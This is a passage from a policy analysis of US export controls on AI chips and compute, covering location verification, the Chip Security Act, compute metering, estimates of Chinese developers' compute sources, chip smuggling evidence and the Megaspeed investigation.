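Even a perfect detector of training would miss some of the computing used to improve models, because a chip that generates attempted answers for reinforcement learning is doing the same thing as a chip that answers a customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and use "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary" as fine-tuning and longer reasoning become more powerful. Detecting training also wouldn't tell BIS whether a customer is abusing the exception for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule, because recommenders have to be trained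 too.

Yonadav Shavit suggested checking the training itself in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep an account of how it had trained each model. An inspector could then repeat a small piece of the training and check whether the result matched the saved record. This would give much stronger evidence than a power reading, but it would also need the developer's cooperation, changes to the chips' software, and a secure place to rerun the work without exposing trade secrets.

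### Duties on cloud providers

The United States has come close to requiring cloud providers to report large training runs. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department published a proposed rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) presented it as both a measure against foreign hackers and a step toward carrying out President Biden's AI order.

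Providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* compares this to the identity checks American banks use to prevent money laundering. The comparison is good, and it also shows the limits of verifying identity. A bank's checks can establish who opened an account, but criminals can pass them, so the bank also monitors payments.

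The proposal included a reporting requirement similar to monitoring payments. If a foreign customer used an American provider to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to tell the department within 15 days. According to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, the report would have covered the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates and the measures protecting the model weights. American providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers report by the same criteria.

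ChinaTalk mainly complained that providers needed a clearer technical definition of the models in question, one they could apply before a training run began. Otherwise a provider would have to judge from the outside whether a customer's model might be good at hacking. The expected end date is also a problem, because a developer that trains continuously has no obvious date to give.

The proposal would also have let the department impose "special measures" on particular foreigners or whole countries. These included a ban on opening or keeping accounts, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* explains. With such a ban, the government could have cut off a Chinese developer's access to chips in Virginia, a power the November 2026 rule doesn't give it.

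No final rule seems to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The identity checks could still go ahead, because they are based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting of training runs has lost its main legal basis, Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal would not have covered a Malaysian-owned data center that was not reselling an American company's service, and such data centers are the main concern of the November 2026 rule.

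BIS has asked for more from data centers that want easier access to chips. In October 2024 it opened its validated end-user program to data centers abroad. To be approved, an operator had to tell BIS about its customers and security arrangements, submit reports and accept visits from American officials.

The usage logs in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule are the closest BIS has come to requiring the records needed to estimate cumulative compute. An operator that wanted thousands of chips every year would have had a strong incentive to keep accurate logs, because it could have lost its approval if officials found false ones.

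Under the January 2026 rule, exporters are asked to describe how their Chinese buyers check customers, but no current rule appears to require regular reports of how much computing any customer has done.

### Checking where a chip is

Some of the information could come from the chip itself. Its location is the simplest thing the chip could help establish, and the usual method relies on the speed of light.

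A trusted server, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key installed by the manufacturer and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay adds at most 100 kilometers to the chip's possible distance from the server.

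If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometers. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, but not in China. Even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Slow equipment or a roundabout cable can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal arrive early, so only a fast reply is good evidence of the chip's location.

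Locating a chip by how quickly it replies requires landmarks in the right places. A reply within 3 milliseconds from a chip near Hanoi shows only that the chip is within 300 kilometers of the landmark, an area that includes part of southern China. The method also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place, so a serious system would need tamper-resistant hardware and occasional visits to confirm that the chips are there.

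Location checks address smuggling, but they don't show who is using a chip or how heavily. A chip in Malaysia that runs day and night for a company in Shanghai passes every location check, and so does an unused chip in the same building, as long as it is connected to the network. Location checks therefore don't reduce the problem of remote access.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May of that year, would originally have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026, and in June Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the annual defense bill.

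The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December. The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The House could vote that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so the Act will probably become law.

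The June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on data center chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country under an American arms embargo or another country the department names. Negotiators may have changed these details since.

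The bill's mechanism doesn't have to be electronic. The department can choose from regular audits at the customer's site, written confirmations by an American company or another reliable party that it still controls the chips, signal-delay checks with a landmark server, and any other method that gives "significant confidence". It can set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Frankfurt might only have to sign a form, while a new operator in Johor might have to install software and admit auditors.

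The bill protects the industry in several ways. It doesn't direct the department to require a "kill switch" (a feature that disables a chip in the wrong place) or physical changes to the hardware for checking location, though it doesn't forbid the department from requiring them under some other power. Chips inside the United States are exempt. The department can also waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage to foreign competitors, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed numerical justification.

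The most useful provision for monitoring compute may be the one on record-keeping. It would let the department record the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad, and require everyone in the supply chain to provide that information. BIS could then add up each user's installed capacity, which it can now only estimate from past shipments. It still wouldn't know how many hours the chips ran, and the record wouldn't necessarily include a data center's cloud customers unless BIS decided that they were the chips' "end-users".

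The bill takes a cautious approach to remote access. It requires an initial study of ways to verify whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed", but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. Two years after the bill becomes law, and annually for three years after that, further studies would consider how to prevent "unauthorized use".

Critics who want stronger controls object to the wording on audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An operator that knows the date can put everything in order beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. The objection is right, and the department could fix the problem in its own regulations.

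Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the bill became law this month, the department could take until December 2027 to require anything, and the requirement would apply only to chips that moved after that. It would not cover chips already installed abroad until someone sold or transferred them.

The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected the committee's version to require ten more BIS employees, costing a total of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. A staff that size couldn't visit many data centers, so the companies would have to pay for most of the auditing, and BIS would have to trust the auditors.

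### Nvidia's software and the argument about feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade group, called the bill's requirements for location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this". His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

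Foster has a stake in the bill, but Nvidia's products support his account. In December 2025 the company announced monitoring software for data center owners. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, which is essentially the method in the bill. The software also tracks power and activity across a customer's chips, which would help anyone estimating cumulative compute.

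Nvidia designed its tool to help honest owners look after expensive equipment. Installation is optional, so smugglers won't install it. To turn the tool into a control, the government would have to make it compulsory and treat a chip's failure to report as a warning sign. The June text moves in that direction by allowing a rule that requires companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

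The White House appears to favor the idea in principle. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, notes that the administration's AI plan calls for exploring location verification and that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has said the work is under way.

### Security, privacy and Chinese suspicions

Any new function on a chip gives attackers another target, and the danger depends on what the function can do. An attacker who broke into a system that only answers location requests might learn where some chips are, or make them appear to be somewhere else. If the system could turn chips off, the attacker might shut down a hospital's computers. The strongest security arguments are about this second kind of system, which the June text doesn't direct anyone to build.

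Owners also have commercial reasons to keep the location of their chips private, and some countries have laws against sending such data abroad. A well-designed check would collect very little data. BIS doesn't need to know which street a chip is on, and the check could show only that the chip is too close to a landmark to be in China. The June text requires the department to explain how the rules would work in countries with strict data laws. Companies have better grounds for objecting to the planned record of every chip's location and user, which is much more intrusive than the signal check.

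China's government suspects that American chips already contain hidden means of access. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing calls in Congress for chips to have tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued publicly that building them in would help hackers.

Nvidia would probably struggle to satisfy Beijing on this point. The company can publish the source code of its monitoring program, as it said it would, but most of the software inside the chip remains secret, and no buyer can inspect 80 billion transistors. A law requiring security mechanisms on exported chips would make the suspicion more reasonable, even if the mechanisms only reported the chips' location.

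How much this matters depends on the buyer. If companies in China avoid lawfully exported H200s because of location checks, Nvidia loses sales, but supporters of the controls will not mind much. If a bank in Jakarta starts to worry that the US government can monitor its computers, however, it may consider Huawei's, and the United States has an interest in preventing that. A system that is open, narrow in scope and checked by outside experts would probably reassure the bank, though not the Chinese government.

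### Meters and licenses that run out

A chip could also measure its own work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which meters on the chip count clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The chip would sign the total and report it periodically. This is the most direct way to measure cumulative compute, and nobody needs to know what program was run.

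Counting clock cycles is easy, but it measures time rather than operations, since a chip's clock keeps running while the chip waits for data. Counting operations is more accurate, but requires a decision about whether a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. The regulator would also have to add up the totals from all the chips a customer used, and a cloud provider would have to identify the customer because the chips have no record of who is using them. Meters would therefore remove the need to guess utilisation, but resellers and shared accounts would make it as hard as before to tell who used the chips.

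A meter can also enforce a limit. James Petrie (2025) has proposed "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a valid license. The license is a small signed file that permits a certain amount of computing. When the chip has used it up, the owner has to get another. The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection.

An H100 at 40 percent utilisation performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days, so a license for that many would last a busy chip about a month and an idle one much longer. Twelve such licenses for each of 1,000 chips would allow 1.2 × 10^25 operations. BIS, or a company acting for it, could refuse a thirteenth license if the chips had disappeared or the owner had taken on a customer that needed permission.

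Such licenses would limit cumulative compute and give a government some power over chips after their sale. Critics of kill switches fear this kind of control. Whoever issued the licenses could shut down data centers in allied countries, by mistake or on purpose, and a thief who stole the signing key could issue licenses to anyone. Designers could reduce these risks, for example by slowing an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it, or by requiring several parties to sign each license. But few foreign governments would want to run their public services on computers that need monthly permission from the US government.

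Petrie's design relies on firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip, so it might not require completely new hardware. The firmware would still have to be on the chip before the sale, because the owner of a diverted H100 that already runs without a license has no reason to install an update that requires one.

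## How much of the compute used by Chinese developers do the controls reach?

At the end of 2025, Chinese developers had access to AI chips with the combined speed of about 2.8 million H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Almost none of that capacity came through an American export license. Chinese companies rented more than a third of it in other countries, and Chinese chipmakers made almost a third.

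The newsletter measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15. The unit measures installed capacity. Like TPP, it ignores memory, so it understates how useful an H20 is for running trained models.

| Source of capacity, end of 2025 | H100e | 90 percent range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips from before the October 2022 controls | 63,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 for both groups of lawful purchases | 2% |
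| Foreign chips sold lawfully after that, below the thresholds | 400,000 | (see above) | 14% |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |

The estimated total ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst based an estimate on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. That analyst admitted to a lot of guesswork and thought both numbers could be wrong.

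A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1,590,000 petaflops (1.59 × 10^21 operations per second) at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, they equal about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, excluding rented capacity.

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute vary mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production that China has about 10 percent of the compute installed since 2022. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million is higher, at about 14 percent of the world total, because it includes rented chips.

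### Lawful purchases and Chinese-made chips

The estimates for lawful purchases are the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue. Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s before the controls, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year when those were legal. They later bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s.

Licensed H200s have added little capacity so far. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported 600,000 H200s in storage. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so importing these would add more capacity than all the foreign AI chips China had lawfully bought by the end of 2025.

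Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C processors. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others make up the rest. Some of the Huawei processors counted as Chinese-made contain silicon that TSMC made in Taiwan. The total is also based on the makers' advertised speeds, which have had little independent testing.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The investment firm Wing VC estimates in *China's Open-Weight Takeover* that domestic memory limits 2026 output to 250,000 to 300,000 910C-class processors, which would be about 190,000 to 230,000 H100 equivalents. This estimate is weaker evidence than Epoch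 AI's production model because it comes from an investor's market overview.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has been more optimistic about Huawei. It calculated that the foundry SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies (bare pieces of silicon) a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Huawei can't turn a die into a competitive AI processor without fast memory, which BIS has controlled since December 2024.

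### Estimating diverted chips

Every estimate of smuggling extrapolates from the cases that investigators and journalists have found, some of which are small. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, or enough to buy about 450 H100s. This figure is a minimum, because C4ADS counted only chips explicitly identified in trade data or other documents.

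Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of the two methods behind this estimate starts with public allegations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this number to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

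The second method estimates sales inside China. Reporters had found dozens of vendors of banned chips, so Epoch AI set a range for the number of vendors and another for how many chips each sold. It then used Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value from each range and multiplying the two, to produce a spread of possible totals. The median was 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

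Two contested cases make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged total: Supermicro servers that prosecutors say went to China, and about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Without the Megaspeed case, the alleged total would fall to about 171,000 H100e.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025, with about half of the 2025 chips from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical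 vendor sells, all three are wrong in the same direction.

### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, put the total much higher, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including supporting equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. A B200 needs perhaps 2 kilowatts, so the same power would run 750,000 B200s, or 1.9 million H100e. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips' own power, these numbers roughly double.

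Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records exports by where the goods are going, while China records imports by where the goods were made. If a factory in Taiwan ships a server it made to Malaysia, and a trader there sends it on to Shenzhen, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China.

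The gap shows that servers reach China through other countries, which is often legal. The customs category includes ordinary servers, most of which need no license. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this and turn to prices. They divided the value of the Indonesian and Malaysian trade by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. They describe this as the price of a chip, but it is closer to the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips.

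An average of $400,000 per unit is good evidence that most of the value is AI hardware, but weaker evidence about how many of the units are. If ordinary servers cost $15,000 each and AI servers cost $450,000, then 89 percent of the units are AI servers. If the AI hardware instead consists of complete racks costing $3 million each, and the other units are ordinary servers, racks make up only 13 percent of the units but still account for 97 percent of the money.

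It is weaker evidence of smuggling. The average has to come from shipments that continued to China, because Malaysian data centers lawfully import many AI servers for their own use. Customs officers may also count a rack as one unit in one country and as many in another. Some AI servers also entered China legally. Nvidia ships licensed H200s from Taiwan through the United States, so China would record them as Taiwanese goods while Taiwan would record an export to the United States. These shipments could explain part of what Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest flow, which comes through the United States. But 40,000 H200s at $50,000 each, including the server, would explain only $2 billion.

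Trade data can also miss smuggled goods. In October 2026 Malaysia said it had intercepted servers with AI chips that were declared as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). If servers mislabelled this way reach China and the importer declares them correctly, the two countries' records will disagree. The importer has little reason to lie, since selling these chips doesn't break Chinese law. If both declarations are false, the servers won't appear in either country's server statistics.

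*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, examines a single route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This comparison is narrower, but it avoids some of the confusion caused by ordinary trade through third countries.

Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e if they were all B200s. These would use about 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts claimed. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for the years through 2025 brings the total to about 1.2 million H100e, which is within the range that 1.5 gigawatts implies. The claim is therefore plausible, but the public trade data do not establish it, and much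 of it depends on SemiAnalysis's private sources.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. But at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for blocking steps against Megaspeed and on chip exports that his own department, among others, had sought for months, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

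### Renting before November 2026

Rented capacity is probably the largest source and the least well measured. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates a lower bound of 670,000 H100e, the total of reported deals with Chinese customers, and an upper bound of about 9 million, the capacity that anybody could have rented. The upper bound is the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, minus sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and what American AI developers and some smaller buyers use.

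King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million is higher because it allows for unreported deals. Some reported deals are for data centers that were still under construction, so even the lower bound may overstate what Chinese companies could use at the time.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e) through a Japanese cloud provider. It also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. Chinese customers there often reserve capacity for five to seven years, so many of these contracts would run well beyond February 2027, the November rule's deadline for existing services.

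In Malaysia, ByteDance is the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware owned by Aolani Cloud. It is also said to provide nearly 70 percent of the business of DayOne, a data center operator, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Michael Parekh (2026) summarizes in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* and that is the source of both figures. Nvidia knew about this market and asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers' share below a limit that has varied from 30 to 49 percent. Even at the lower limit, a partner with 10,000 B200s could have rented nearly 3,000 of them to Chinese companies, about nine times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

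The delay in communicating over long distances doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts that they can. The chips that have to exchange data quickly can all be in the same building in Johor, and a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't matter to engineers checking progress from Shanghai. Engineers can also travel to the chips. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to bring the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the report.

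No one seems to have published a good estimate of how much compute Chinese companies are renting in 2026. A former Biden administration official cited by Parekh says that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are importing about $80 billion of AI chips this year. At $50,000 each, that would be 1.6 million chips, or 4 million H100e if all were B200s. Many of these chips serve customers from countries other than China, and some may be counted twice as they move between the three importing countries. But if Chinese companies rent even a quarter of them, their rented capacity has roughly doubled since the end of 2025.

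### Which controls reach which chips?

| Source | Controls that apply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before October 2022 | None | All of it, until the chips wear out |
| Lawful sales since then | Performance thresholds, letters to companies, license terms | Chips delivered before BIS tightened a limit |
| Diverted | License requirements, which now cover most buyers in five more countries | Chips already in China |
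| Rented abroad | Since November 2026, a license for suppliers above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Smaller rentals and recommender systems |
| Rented in the United States | Limits on support for weapons and military intelligence | Ordinary commercial work |
| Chinese-made | Limits on equipment, design software, know-how, memory and foreign foundries | Chips that Chinese plants can make without further imports |

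Before November 2026, the controls on finished chips did not restrict most of this capacity. Renting, Chinese production and lawful purchases made up 84 percent of ChinaTalk's total, and the other 16 percent was obtained despite the controls. Because Chinese developers rent so much capacity, the November rule could affect more Chinese computing than any earlier limit on finished chips. Nobody knows how much of the rented capacity is in the United States, where the rule has almost no effect. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing goes to Chinese customers, and none would answer.

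None of the controls limits how long a Chinese company runs the chips it already has. At 40 percent utilisation, 2.8 million H100e would perform about 3.5 × 10^28 16-bit operations in a year, enough for some 350 training runs of 10^26 operations. Chinese companies use much of this compute to serve customers, and the chips are divided among them. But a well-funded Chinese developer can assemble enough chips for a large training run. The chip shortage affects how many such runs the industry can do, and how much compute is left for experiments and users.

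### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Supporters of the controls can cite statements by Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 the head of Alibaba's Qwen team said that serving customers used most of its compute and left little for research. These developers have an interest in explaining why they are behind, but they would also have commercial reasons not to admit that they are.

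The difference in capacity is also large. King projects that Chinese companies will own less than 5 percent as much compute as American ones in 2026. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American AI data center, according to Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors tighter controls, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether one counts 8-bit or 4-bit operations. Exports, smuggling and renting have all reduced the actual advantage.

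Critics argue that Chinese models are good despite the controls. According to Wing VC, Chinese open-weight models went in eighteen months from a negligible share to a majority of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. However, OpenRouter's customers are not typical, and a cheap model can be popular without being the best. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. It also suggests that scarce compute encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which they then published.

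Huang makes the commercial version of this argument. Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* that Huang called the controls "a failure" and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. The controls have clearly given Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. But Chinese chipmakers can gain market share even during a severe shortage, and Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei suggest that Chinese chips are nowhere near replacing what Nvidia could have sold.

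It is hard to say how much better Chinese models would be without the controls, because the controls are only one reason Chinese developers have less compute. Another is that they have less money to spend on it. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In 2026, Beijing's own restrictions have also kept far more H200s out of the mainland than have entered it.

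Examining the models doesn't settle the question either, because a strong Chinese model may owe its quality to clever engineering, to training on the answers of another company's model, or to restricted chips. Researchers have found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), but such signs alone can't show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them legally. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40 percent of the top models it examined.

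The controls have probably reduced Chinese developers' total compute by more than they have held back the best Chinese models. A developer can use its scarce chips for its most important training run, copy published methods and rent the rest of the compute it needs. The November rule will make renting harder. If Chinese companies lose much of their capacity abroad after February 2027, their next models should give better evidence of how much the chips matter, unless Beijing lets in the H200s from Hong Kong at the same time.

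## How does the choice of target affect enforcement?

What an investigator has to prove depends on what the rule controls. If a rule bans sending H100s to China without a license, an H100 in a Shanghai server room is strong evidence that somebody broke it. But if the rule bans supplying chips to a Malaysian data center knowing that it will rent them to a Chinese company, the chips' location matches the paperwork and doesn't reveal a violation. The investigator then needs contracts, messages and billing records, most of which belong to the suspects.

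The table compares five designs. The United States has written rules of every kind except a limit on a customer's cumulative compute.

| Design | What triggers the duty | Who has to notice | Evidence of a breach | When someone can find it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip threshold | Sending a chip above the limit to a listed country | The exporter | The chip, its datasheet and shipping records | Before shipment, or whenever the chip turns up | Chip makers and all buyers in the listed countries |
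| Quantity cap | The shipment that takes the total over the limit | Whoever keeps the running total | Sales records from every supplier, or a count on site | After someone adds up the shipments | Buyers who order late, and whoever keeps count |
| End-use rule | Supplying or redirecting chips for a restricted use, if the supplier knows | The seller, and later the data center operator | Messages and contracts that show what the supplier knew | Usually after the use has begun | Sellers and operators, who have to investigate customers |
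| Rule on the user's headquarters | Supplying a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country | The seller | Company registers, bank records and proof of who controls the buyer | Before the sale if the buyer is honest, otherwise when someone exposes a front company | Sellers, and foreign subsidiaries with harmless businesses |
| Limit on cumulative compute | A customer's total passes the limit | The cloud provider, or several providers together | Metered hours or operations, matched to one customer | As the total builds up, if somebody is adding it | Providers, who keep the records, and customers, who lose some privacy |

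A chip threshold is easiest to enforce when the chip ships directly to the country the rule targets. Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia needed no license. If one of them sent chips on to China, the original seller was generally liable only if it knew, so enforcement depended on the seller's knowledge rather than on the chip. In November, BIS began requiring a license for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, whatever the seller knows about the buyer.

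Quantity caps are hard to enforce because the shipment that exceeds the cap looks just like the ones before it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer order about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, so a buyer using ten front companies could have ordered about 17,000. The 50 percent limit in the January 2026 rule is much easier to check because it compares a company's sales in China with its sales in the United States, and the company has both figures.

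A provider could anticipate a breach of a limit on cumulative compute. A customer who has used 80 percent of an annual allowance by August will probably exceed it, and the provider can question the customer in September, before the limit is reached. But nothing crosses a border when the total passes the limit, so customs officers would not discover a breach by chance.

### The Megaspeed investigation

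The most prominent enforcement case so far concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that Alice Huang founded in 2023. According to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal side. The government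 blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection.

On 8 December prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed new charges alleging that a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, financed purchases of Nvidia-based servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), the scheme covered servers worth more than $2.5 billion, and some went to a Megaspeed customer that appears to be Alibaba. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

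Much of Megaspeed's business may have been legal at the time. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and found $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. The documents don't show any hardware reaching China. Some of the largest entries are for computing power that Megaspeed agreed to supply to Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, from data centers outside China. Before November 2026, such rentals generally needed no license, but sending the same servers to Shanghai was a crime. To prove smuggling, investigators therefore have to show where particular machines went.

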